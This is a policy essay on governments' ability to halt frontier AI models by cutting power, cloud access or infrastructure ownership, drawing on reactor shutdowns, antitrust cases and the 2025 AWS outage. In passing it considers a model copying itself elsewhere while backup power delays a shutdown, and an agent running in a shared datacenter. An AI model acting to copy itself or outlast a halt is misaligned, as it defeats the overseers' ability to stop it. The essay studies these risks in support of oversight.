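The US government has more control over the operation of nuclear reactors than of any other kind of power plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can suspend a reactor's licence immediately when public health, safety or interest requires it, and the owner can ask for a hearing afterwards. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Neither of its reactors restarted until 1989. In 1979 the agency ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours because it doubted whether their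 pipes could withstand earthquakes.

Most of the owners in these cases were private companies that wanted to keep selling electricity, and all of them obeyed. They had little choice, because running a reactor without a licence is a crime and the NRC also licenses the individual operators in the control room. The NRC stations inspectors at operating plants, so it can check for itself that a reactor has stopped. No comparable agency has inspectors at AI datacenters or at the gas plants that supply them.

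The NRC's orders have concerned the safety of the reactors themselves. A developer whose reactor was working perfectly would argue that the agency had no authority over how the electricity was used. The Atomic Energy Act does allow the NRC to suspend licences for broader reasons of national defence and security, but only after Congress has declared war or a national emergency.

Shutting down a reactor would stop a datacenter only if the reactor supplied it directly. The restarted Three Mile Island unit will feed the grid, so Microsoft's datacenters would keep running if the NRC shut the unit down.

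### Harm to others

Cutting off a 1 GW datacenter would not necessarily endanger the rest of the grid. The grid has to keep supply and demand in balance from second to second, so a sudden loss of demand pushes its frequency and voltage up. Waters explains in *How AI's Demand for Electricity Challenges the Bulk Power System* that the huge and rapidly varying demand of AI computing strains a system built to hold a steady frequency. But in July 2024 the grid lost 1.5 GW of demand without warning, and no wider blackout followed. A planned cut would be easier to manage, since operators could turn down power plants at the same time.

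The greater harm would probably be inside the building. The agent in the Brown scenario runs in a shared datacenter, where cutting the power could also stop the computers of hundreds of unrelated organisations. If the site had backup generators, tenants with poor backup could lose their services while the agent kept running on a server with good backup. Switching off only the agent's racks would be much better for everyone else, but someone inside would have to do it.

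A power cut that left a datacenter on diesel for several days could also harm people living nearby. Wittenberg (2026) writes in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* that the January orders could have forced datacenters to burn diesel and exposed surrounding communities to dangerous emissions.

Cutting off other sources of power would put different people at risk. Closing a pipeline that also serves a town could leave homes without heat, though closing a valve on the datacenter's own branch line would not. Shutting down a reactor that feeds the grid would remove about a gigawatt from other customers' supply, which could cause a shortage on a very hot or cold day. A gas plant with no grid connection serves only its datacenter, so stopping it would affect no other electricity customers. In that respect, an off-grid site is easier to stop responsibly than one that shares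 its supply.

### What on-site generation changes

The effect of on-site generation on a government's control depends on the fuel and on whether the site keeps its grid connection.

| Power supply | Who could cut it off | How long a 1 GW site could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Grid only | Utility | No time at all |
| Grid with diesel backup | Utility, then whoever controls fuel deliveries | One or two days at full power |
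| Off-grid gas plant | Pipeline company or plant operator | An hour or two, plus any stored fuel |
| Gas plant with a grid connection | Pipeline company and utility together | Until both cut it off |
| Reactor supplying the site directly | Plant operator, under an NRC order | Until the operator shuts it down |

Backup generators delay a halt, and an off-grid gas plant mostly moves control from the utility to the pipeline company. Neither permanently removes the government's physical ability to stop the site. Solar panels and batteries would come closer to doing so because they need no fuel deliveries. But running a 1 GW datacenter on solar power alone would take roughly 25,000 acres of panels, which police could easily find and disconnect.

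The delay from backup power could be decisive if a model was trying to copy itself elsewhere, but it would matter much less for a training run with two months left. If a pipeline company controls a datacenter's energy supply instead of a utility, the government loses little of its current legal power, because it has no quick way to make a utility disconnect a datacenter over a dangerous model either. The change matters more for laws that Congress or the states might pass. They could fairly easily extend a switch like the one in Texas to AI emergencies for customers on the grid, but they would need separate rules for pipelines and private power plants.

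Pomerantz wants governments to offer faster grid connections to datacenters that operate and pay for their power in ways that benefit other customers. He is concerned about electricity bills and pollution, but governments could use the same bargain to help them halt AI. A developer in a hurry might accept a disconnection switch, with controls that also stop its backup generators, if it could connect to the grid years sooner. Developers that have already built their own power plants would have much less reason to agree.

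## What essential-facilities and separation cases teach

A government worried about how much infrastructure a developer owns could try to make the developer share it or sell it. Under the essential-facilities doctrine in competition law, a company may have to share infrastructure that its rivals need and can't reasonably duplicate. Forcing a sale usually requires structural separation, a legal ban on one company owning two specified layers of an industry. The essential-facilities doctrine can't halt a model, because it only gives more companies access to the infrastructure. Separation could put the infrastructure in the hands of independent companies, which officials could order to cut off the developer, but past separations took many years.

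### Bridges, power lines and telephone exchanges

In the early twentieth century, 24 railroads ended at St. Louis and none ran through it. To cross the Mississippi or reach the city's businesses, they had to use bridges, ferries and connecting tracks that the Terminal Railroad Association controlled. Fourteen of the railroads owned the association, and any one of them could veto a new member. The government sued to break up the association. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the Supreme Court held that the arrangement violated the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, because the other railroads had to use the terminals but had no say in running them. The Court didn't order a break-up. It gave the owners 90 days to submit a plan that would admit any railroad as a joint owner and let non-owners use the terminals on equal terms. It would consider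 a break-up only if they failed to agree on a plan.

Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas, 91% of the towns in its area. When its franchises in several of them expired, residents voted to set up municipal systems. Otter Tail refused to sell wholesale power to two of these towns or to carry power to them from other suppliers. One of them, Elbow Lake, built its own generating plant. In *United States v. Otter Tail Power Co* (1971), a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to stop refusing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld most of that order in 1973, even though the federal power regulator could already make utilities connect to each other and had done so for Elbow Lake.

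MCI built a microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis to sell long-distance service to businesses. It needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers, and AT&T refused some of the connections. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out a four-part test in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983). The plaintiff must show that:

1. a monopolist controls the essential facility
2. a competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it
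3. the monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it
4. the monopolist could feasibly provide it

AT&T's local network met all four conditions of the essential-facilities test, since duplicating millions of miles of cable would have made no economic sense. A jury had awarded MCI $600 million, which antitrust law tripled to $1.8 billion. The appeals court upheld AT&T's liability for refusing to connect MCI but rejected some of MCI's other claims and ordered a new trial on damages.

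The owner of a network can cut off a rival's customers quickly, as AT&T did to MCI in 1974. A judge had ordered AT&T to provide connections to MCI, but an appeals court reversed the order on April 15. The next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice. On April 23 the FCC ordered AT&T to provide the connections, and AT&T complied within ten days. MCI's antitrust suit, filed the month before the disconnection, was still going nine years later.

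### Trinko and the European cases

The Supreme Court cast doubt on the essential-facilities doctrine in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon, New York's main local telephone company, to share its network with rivals. In late 1999 the rivals complained that Verizon was not filling many of their customers' orders. After federal and state regulators investigated, Verizon paid $3 million to the Treasury, became liable to its rivals for another $10 million and had to report regularly on its performance. A law firm that was a customer of one of the rivals then sued Verizon under antitrust law.

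The Court dismissed the antitrust claim. It wrote that it had "never recognized" the essential-facilities doctrine, and that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already compel access. It also thought judges were badly placed to supervise a sharing arrangement day to day. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024), a law review article, criticises the decision for undermining several established antitrust doctrines, including essential facilities.

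The regulators' role in the case is more useful than the doctrine to anyone who wants to control AI infrastructure. The regulators could fine Verizon, demand reports and suspend its permission to sell long-distance service. They had resolved the complaint and lifted the extra reporting by July 2000, three and a half years before the Supreme Court ruled.

Europe's original test was also strict. *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with 3.6% of national circulation, wanted its much larger rival Mediaprint to include it in the country's only nationwide home-delivery service. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Oscar Bronner* (1998) that Mediaprint could refuse, because the service was not indispensable. *Der Standard* could also sell by post, in shops and at kiosks. Its small size was not enough to justify access either. It would have had to show that a second delivery service would be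 uneconomic even for newspapers with a circulation like Mediaprint's.

The court relaxed this test for digital platforms in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). In 2018 the energy company Enel asked Google to make an app for finding car chargers compatible with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The court held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app can survive without the platform, provided the owner built the platform for other companies to use. The owner may have to develop the missing software within a reasonable time, and may charge for it. It can still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security. Italy's highest administrative court largely upheld the authority's decision in October 2025, according to Orsi, a competition lawyer in Rome.

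### Applying the MCI test to a developer

Neither SpaceXAI's turbines near Memphis nor Google's transatlantic Dunant cable looks like an essential facility.

| Requirement | SpaceXAI's turbines | Google's Dunant cable |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls it | No. Utilities and private suppliers also sell power. | Probably not. Other companies own cables across the Atlantic. |
| Rivals can't duplicate it | Hard to show. Dozens of American datacenter projects plan their own generation. | Hard to show. Microsoft and Meta share a cable to Spain, and Amazon plans one to Ireland. |
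| The owner has refused access | Doubtful. SpaceXAI already rents computing to Anthropic. | Only if a rival has asked for capacity and Google has said no. |
| Sharing is feasible | Only if there is power to spare. | Probably. An owner can sell individual pairs of fibres. |

A large cloud platform would be a better candidate, particularly in Europe, where the Android Auto judgment covers platforms built for other companies to use. But a developer that wanted access would still have to prove that the cloud company was dominant, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete for the same customers.

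Even if a rival won an essential-facilities case, SpaceXAI would have to sell it electricity and Google would have to carry its data, but neither company would have to stop training or running a model. The order might make AI harder to halt by helping the rival train its own model.

The government can bring these cases itself, as it did against the St. Louis railroads and Otter Tail. When it wins, others gain access, and they may then argue about the terms. In *Terminal Railroad Association v. United States* (1924), some of the railroads accused others of contempt for failing to pay their share of the terminal charges. The Supreme Court ruled that the original decree did not cover the question. The government had filed its complaint almost 19 years earlier, in November 1905, according to the Court.

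The doctrine could also discourage a company from helping with a halt. If Google disconnected a rival developer from its cloud because it thought the rival's model was dangerous, the rival might sue and say that safety was a pretext. AT&T said it was protecting the public interest when it refused MCI's connections, but the jury didn't believe it. Google would have some defences, since the European Court of Justice allows refusals for security, and the Seventh Circuit accepted that a regulated carrier is not liable if it refuses in good faith for concrete reasons of public interest. A company acting on a government order would be much safer from liability than one acting on its own judgement. A shutdown law could remove the remaining doubt by barring customers from suing a supplier for obeying it.

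### Railroads that owned coal mines

Structural separation changes who owns the infrastructure, so it has more to offer a government that wants someone else to order.

In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying goods across state lines if they had produced the goods or had an interest in them. This rule, the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act, mainly targeted Pennsylvania railroads that owned coal mines and competed with the independent mines whose coal they carried. It exempted timber and anything a railroad needed for its own operations, such as coal for its locomotives.

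Railroads could easily avoid the clause. In *United States v. Delaware & Hudson Co.* (1909), the Supreme Court held that owning shares in a coal company did not by itself give a railroad an interest in the coal. Railroads could therefore move their mines into separate companies and keep the shares. In later rulings the Court looked more closely at who was in control, but it did not order the Reading railroad and its coal company to separate until 1920.

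The U.S. Supreme Court had been less willing to treat separate incorporation as independence in St. Louis, where it observed that the Terminal company was "not an independent corporation at all". A rule for AI would need the same scepticism, because if Google put its cables into a subsidiary, an official could be sending orders to a company still run by the same people.

Another provision of the Hepburn Act did more for public control. It let the Interstate Commerce Commission prescribe how railroads kept their accounts and send examiners to inspect them. The provision applied to every railroad under the commission's authority, whether or not the railroad owned a mine.

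### Utilities and their holding companies

By the early 1930s, a few holding companies controlled most of America's private electricity industry through layers of subsidiaries spread over many states. State regulators could examine a local utility but not the parent company that charged it for loans and services. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 made the parent companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised their finances and their dealings with their subsidiaries. The Act also generally limited each holding company to a single connected system and related businesses.

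The SEC took until the 1950s to finish most of the break-ups. The break-ups left companies that regulators could understand and reach, but a utility could still own its power plants, its transmission lines and the wires to people's homes, as Otter Tail did. This is some evidence that regulators can control an integrated company if they can see its books and it stays within their territory.

Congress repealed the Act in 2005. Federal and state regulators kept the right to inspect holding companies' records, but the limits on what those companies could own ended. Before the repeal, a technology company that bought an ordinary utility might have had to give up either the utility or its other businesses. But the Act would not have stopped a developer from generating electricity only for its own use, because the Act defined electric utilities as companies that produced or delivered power for sale.

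The commodities clause similarly did not cover a railroad's own supplies, and CALEA, the American wiretapping law, does not cover private networks. Lawmakers were thinking of companies that served the public or competed with their own customers. A developer that builds a power plant for its own models does neither, so Congress could not cover it by copying the old wording.

### The AT&T break-up

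The US government sued AT&T in November 1974, alleging that the company used its control of local telephone service to hold back competitors in long distance and equipment. They settled in January 1982, and on January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance business and equipment factories. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and could not sell most long-distance service themselves.

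The break-up of AT&T gave officials more independent operators to deal with. Local companies now billed AT&T for connecting its long-distance calls, so there was a record of these transactions outside AT&T. They also no longer had a stake in whether AT&T beat MCI.

The Defense Department had opposed the case, partly because it wanted to deal with one company in an emergency. The settlement met this objection by requiring the regional companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The National Coordinating Center opened at about the same time to bring the government and the carriers together. It later took charge of requests to shut down mobile service.

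The Defense Department's concern matches the argument that a halt is easier with fewer parties, but the break-up divided AT&T in two ways. Separating local from long-distance service put different layers under different owners. A government trying to cut off one building's long-distance calls could then go to either the local company or the long-distance carrier. Dividing local service among seven companies meant that a nationwide shutdown needed all seven to act. Someone designing a separation for AI would want to put the layers under different owners without splitting any one layer among several companies.

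### Proposals to separate the layers of AI

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, both American law professors, make the best-known case for separating ownership within the AI industry in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers, from chips at the bottom through cloud computing and models to applications, and find that a few companies dominate the lower ones. They draw on railroad, utility and telephone law to propose banning companies from owning certain combinations of layers, requiring them to serve customers on equal terms, and creating publicly owned alternatives. They worry mainly that an owner of scarce infrastructure can favour its own products over those of companies that depend on it.

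A ban along these lines would affect some developers much more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their computing, so a rule separating clouds from models would change little for them. Google would have to separate its AI laboratory from its cloud business, and SpaceXAI would face a similar choice now that it rents out computing. The ban might not apply to Meta, since it builds datacenters mainly for itself.

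The four layers do not include power plants or cables, so Google's cloud business could become independent of Google's models and still own its cables and generators. That would probably be enough to halt a model, because the new cloud company could disconnect the developer. A law that made Google sell its power plants but let it keep its chips would help officials less. An outside company could then cut the electricity, but only Google could shut down one model without stopping everything else on the site.

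### What separation adds to licensing

If a government licensed every layer, it could impose conditions on an integrated developer directly. The United States already licenses some layers this way. Google has to be able to interrupt traffic on its Pacific cable, and nuclear plants have federal inspectors on site. No federal law requires a similar licence for a datacenter or a model. Licensing these too would give officials the authority to order a halt. Separation alone would not, because an independent power company still needs a lawful reason to disconnect its customer.

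Separation would restore the intermediary that integration removed. This would matter most against a developer that is prepared to lose its licence, but it would work only if the new owner were independent in practice. A power company whose plant serves a single AI campus under a 20-year contract might be almost as reluctant to disconnect it as the developer would be.

Electricity regulators have got independent operators for power lines without forcing the owners to sell. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered utilities to open their transmission lines to competitors and to keep the staff who ran the lines apart from those who sold power. Many utilities then handed control of their lines to independent organisations. PJM, for example, directs the flow of power over lines that its member utilities own.

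Governments could similarly require, as a condition of an AI datacenter's permit, that an independent operator control its main electrical switches and outside network connections while the developer continued to own them. The operator would keep its own records of power use and data transfers, and would have staff on site who knew how to disconnect the building. This would give a government that wants to halt a model most of the benefits of separation, although the developer would have to trust outsiders with sensitive equipment.

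### How long these cases take

| Case | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Railroad | Government sues, 1905 | Order to admit other railroads, 1912 | More than 6 years |
| Otter Tail | Government sues, 1969 | Supreme Court upholds most of the order, 1973 | About 4 years |
| MCI | MCI sues, 1974 | Appeals court upholds liability, 1983 | About 9 years |
| Android Auto | Enel asks for access, 2018 | Italian court upholds the fine, 2025 | About 7 years |
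| AT&T break-up | Government sues, 1974 | Local companies become independent, 1984 | About 9 years |
| Utility holding companies | Congress passes the Act, 1935 | Most break-ups complete, 1950s | About 20 years |

Breaking up AT&T took about nine years, enough time for a developer to complete 36 consecutive three-month training runs. Courts can move faster when they issue temporary orders. MCI asked for one in November 1973 and got it by the end of December, but an appeals court reversed it three and a half months later. A temporary order to sell a power plant would be harder to get, because a judge could not easily undo the sale.

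Governments would therefore need to arrange separation before an emergency, and banning future combinations would be quicker than undoing existing ones. Most of the on-site generation planned for American datacenters is still unbuilt, so a ban passed soon would cover it. But the ban would delay developers' projects, and they would lobby against it.

Such a ban also has to stay in force. When Congress authorised the Merchants' Bridge at St. Louis, which opened in 1890, it barred shareholders in any other railway bridge company from buying shares in it, to keep the new bridge a potential competitor. Congress later removed the restriction, and the Terminal Railroad Association took control of the bridge shortly afterwards.

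## Whether dependence deters governments from acting

Shutdown laws and antitrust cases both depend on officials being willing to use their powers. Officials might hesitate to stop a company that hospitals, armies or pension savers rely on.

People may depend on a developer's models or on infrastructure that also serves many others, such as Amazon's cloud or SpaceX's satellites. Only the second kind of dependence follows from vertical integration, because people would depend on the models whether the developer owned its servers or rented them.

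### The review of SpaceX's contracts

During a public falling-out with Elon Musk in June 2025, President Trump threatened to end the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk responded by threatening to decommission SpaceX's Dragon, then the only American spacecraft able to carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station, but he soon backed down.

The White House ordered the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion, according to KSL's *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*. People familiar with the order said it would let the administration move fast if Trump decided to act. On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked agencies for "scorecards" listing each contract's value and any viable competitors. *Trump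 officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that White House and Pentagon officials concluded that most of the contracts were critical to defence and NASA's missions.

The government had few alternatives to SpaceX. The defence analyst Todd Harrison, quoted by The Daily Beast, said "There's no replacing SpaceX" because the other launch companies lacked the capacity. In the latest round of government launch awards, SpaceX had won 28 and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin seven.

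This is the best-documented case of officials considering action against an owner of infrastructure and finding that they needed the owner too much. But they were considering whether to stop buying from SpaceX to punish Musk, and officials facing a dangerous model would have a much better reason to act despite their dependence. Dependence may also not have been the only thing holding them back, because it was unclear whether they could legally cancel the contracts.

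Since SpaceX acquired xAI, the same company carries astronauts and trains frontier models. The government could halt one of SpaceXAI's models without cancelling any rocket launches, but the company might retaliate, as Musk threatened to do with Dragon. Carrying out that threat would have been expensive for SpaceX too, because Dragon flies under a NASA contract worth roughly $5 billion.

Governments can reduce this kind of dependence, though slowly. Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking for contingency plans in case the SpaceX contracts ended. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) reports that the European Union had already recommended developing its own satellite providers. Bloomberg Government's *NASA Opening Up SpaceX Moon Landing Contract to Competition* (2025) reports that in October 2025, after delays to SpaceX's Starship rocket, NASA's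 acting head said he was opening the company's contract for landing astronauts on the Moon to competitors. That contract was for a future mission, so NASA could look for another supplier without grounding any astronauts.

### What stops when a cloud region fails

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its datacenters into regions. Starting late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, a fault in its Northern Virginia region disrupted customers for about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services rely. Two copies of a program maintained the database's internet addresses. One was running late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, which the other then deleted as out of date. That left no addresses, so nothing could open a new connection to the database.

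Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but full recovery took almost 12 more hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to them all. Amazon had no established procedure for this. A government that shut down a region and then reversed the decision might also find that services took many hours to return.

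The fault affected 142 of Amazon's own services, according to PPC Land. Downdetector, a website where users report outages, received more than 11 million reports about more than 2,500 companies, according to Salina Post (2025). MobileSyrup (2025) gives a later total of over 17 million. These totals count user reports, so they only roughly indicate how many people lost a service.

SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that people lost access to ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity, the payment app Venmo and other services. People in Britain reported problems with the tax authority and with banks including Lloyds and Halifax, according to The Independent. Some Amazon customers in other regions could not sign in to their accounts because the sign-in system depended on the Virginia region.

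Deliberately cutting the region's power would do more damage than this outage did. In October 2025, servers that were already running kept working, and customers mostly had trouble starting new ones or connecting to other services. A power cut would stop the running servers too, once any backup power ran out. Officials could warn customers first, though. During the October outage, customers who had kept live copies of their databases in other regions could still use them.

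The region also had disruptions in December 2021 and June 2023, each lasting hours, according to The Star's *Factbox-Amazon cloud outage* (2025). Its customers can evidently cope with outages that short, but a halt that had to last for weeks would be much harder on them.

### Dedicated and shared sites

How many bystanders a halt affects depends mainly on what the government shuts down.

| Target | What stops | Who else loses out |
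|---|---|---|
| One model | That model on every server its developer controls | Its users, who may be able to switch to another model |
| A site used only for training | The training runs there | Few people outside the developer |
| A site where one developer serves customers | Part of that developer's capacity | Its customers, unless it can move the work |
| A shared datacenter | Every tenant's computers | Tenants unconnected with the model |
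| A cloud region | Many datacenters and the services that rely on them | Potentially thousands of companies and public bodies |

The June 2026 directive was a halt of the first kind, and it did not affect Amazon's other customers. A government would need to cut off a shared site only if the developer and the cloud company had both failed to stop the model, or if the government could not trust them to stop it.

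Several of the largest AI sites have a single main user, so frontier training runs are easier to stop without harming bystanders than the agent in the Brown University scenario, which shared its datacenter with unrelated organisations. More such sites are coming, because Anthropic expects its dedicated datacenter programme, Anthropic Direct, to provide a growing share of its computing. The rent on its five-year leases alone comes to $125.2 billion before interest, according to Forlini.

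A developer that builds a campus purely for its own use owns several layers of infrastructure without making anyone else dependent on them. Meta's datacenters, for example, mostly serve Meta, so the concern about shared infrastructure applies much less to it than to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX.

The distinction between dedicated and shared sites may not last, because the same chips can train a model one week and run one for customers the next. A developer that feared a shutdown could move a hospital's AI service onto its training site and then warn officials that a shutdown would endanger patients. Governments could prevent this by requiring, as a condition of a large site's permit, that critical services run elsewhere or have a tested backup.

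Anthropic has software that distributes its work among different chips and cloud providers. If officials closed one site, the software could spare customers an outage, but it could also keep a dangerous model running.

### Money at stake

A company can also become hard to stop because so many others have invested in it. In early November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Eight days later, the company raised the figure to $900.9 billion. About half falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

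Anthropic may have to pay for some of this capacity even if it does not use it. Its income is less certain, because customers mostly pay for what they use and many have no long-term contract. The company told investors that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). A long halt of its main models could therefore leave landlords and chip suppliers unpaid.

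A short halt would probably not leave Anthropic unable to pay its commitments. At the end of September 2026, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than twice the $70.7 billion due over the following 12 months. It could also escape some later payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the total then, was subject to conditions or termination rights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay if demand is weaker than expected.

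Many other people now have a stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. A 10% fall from there would wipe out $200 billion. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) explains that index funds and American retirement accounts could soon hold the shares. Officials who ordered a halt might therefore hear from savers who had never used Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also have reasons to object, since each is a supplier, investor and customer of Anthropic.

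Anthropic owns very little infrastructure, so none of this exposure comes from ownership. Renting may spread the losses more widely. If the government halted a model that Google had trained in datacenters it had funded itself, Google and its shareholders would bear most of the losses. If it halted one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's landlords, their lenders and the companies building their power plants could lose money too, and all of them could complain to their representatives.

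### Lobbying

When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against the order, according to Fortune (2026). Officials later lifted the restrictions in return for several promises, so it is hard to tell how much the arguments mattered.

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a California shutdown bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both rented their computing power but took different sides, so ownership does not explain their positions.

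Larger companies can afford more lobbying. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and OpenAI less than $2 million, though Meta lobbied on many subjects besides AI. AI companies and their executives also fund political groups, some of which support regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger rules.

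If Barnett is right that society's dependence on AI is harder to reverse than the companies' influence, waiting until people cannot do without a model is a greater risk for a government than current lobbying.

### Governments that acted anyway

The Commerce Department sent the June directive even though the company was preparing one of the largest share sales in history. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune that anyone betting on AI companies should have expected the government to intervene. Investors still bought the shares five months later. An official considering another 18-day halt can point out that the last one did no lasting damage to the company's value.

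The Pentagon had also been reducing its dependence on Anthropic. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models, less than four months after the two fell out over military uses of Claude. It said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". It could switch because other developers sold models that could do similar work, whereas nobody else could take over SpaceX's launches. Governments may therefore find it easier to stop depending on an AI model than on a network or a rocket, at least while several developers have models of similar quality.

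Governments have acted against companies that were harder to replace than AI developers, such as AT&T in 1918 and the steelmakers in 1952. But officials took over those businesses to keep them running, because the country depended on them. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a closer precedent for halting AI, because it stopped a major manufacturer's aircraft from flying and forced airlines to cancel flights.

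### How deterrence would show itself

If officials never issue an order, an outsider cannot easily tell why. They may have seen no danger, lacked the legal power, got what they wanted informally, or feared the consequences of issuing one.

Britain's treatment of AWS is one such ambiguous case. Since January 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate companies such as AWS as critical suppliers to the financial sector. It had not designated AWS when the company had an outage that October, and the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee wrote to ask why, according to Computer Weekly (2025). Fear of disruption is a weak explanation, because designation would have brought more supervision without cutting any bank off from AWS. The Treasury may simply have been slow.

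Inaction is easier to see when the law requires a government to act. In 2024 Congress banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and the app went offline for less than a day. Trump then repeatedly ordered officials not to enforce the ban, until a deal transferred the business a year later. TikTok had about 170 million American users, and Trump credited it with helping him win young voters. Its popularity was not his only motive, because he also wanted a sale. TikTok kept its American users' data on servers run by Oracle, which suggests that a service can be politically hard to stop even when its owner doesn't own the infrastructure.

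Internal documents would be stronger evidence, but they may take years to appear. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug cartels launder money, and it paid $1.9 billion to avoid prosecution. Four years later, Republican staff of a House committee published records showing that some Justice Department officials had recommended prosecuting the bank. Britain's finance minister had warned American officials that prosecution could endanger financial stability. The SpaceX scorecards are similar records, and the public learned of them within weeks only because people leaked them.

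Researchers could also compare governments with different amounts at stake. After the second 737 MAX crash, on March 10, 2019, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, the European Union on March 12, and the United States, where Boeing builds it, on March 13. The American regulator said it had been waiting for data, which may be true. If American officials repeatedly acted later than others against American developers, or issued narrower orders to Amazon than to smaller companies for the same conduct, deterrence would be a better explanation than chance.

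Lieu's bill would require officials to explain to Congress only the shutdown orders they issue. Congress could also require them to report, in confidence if necessary, each time they seriously consider an order and decide against it.
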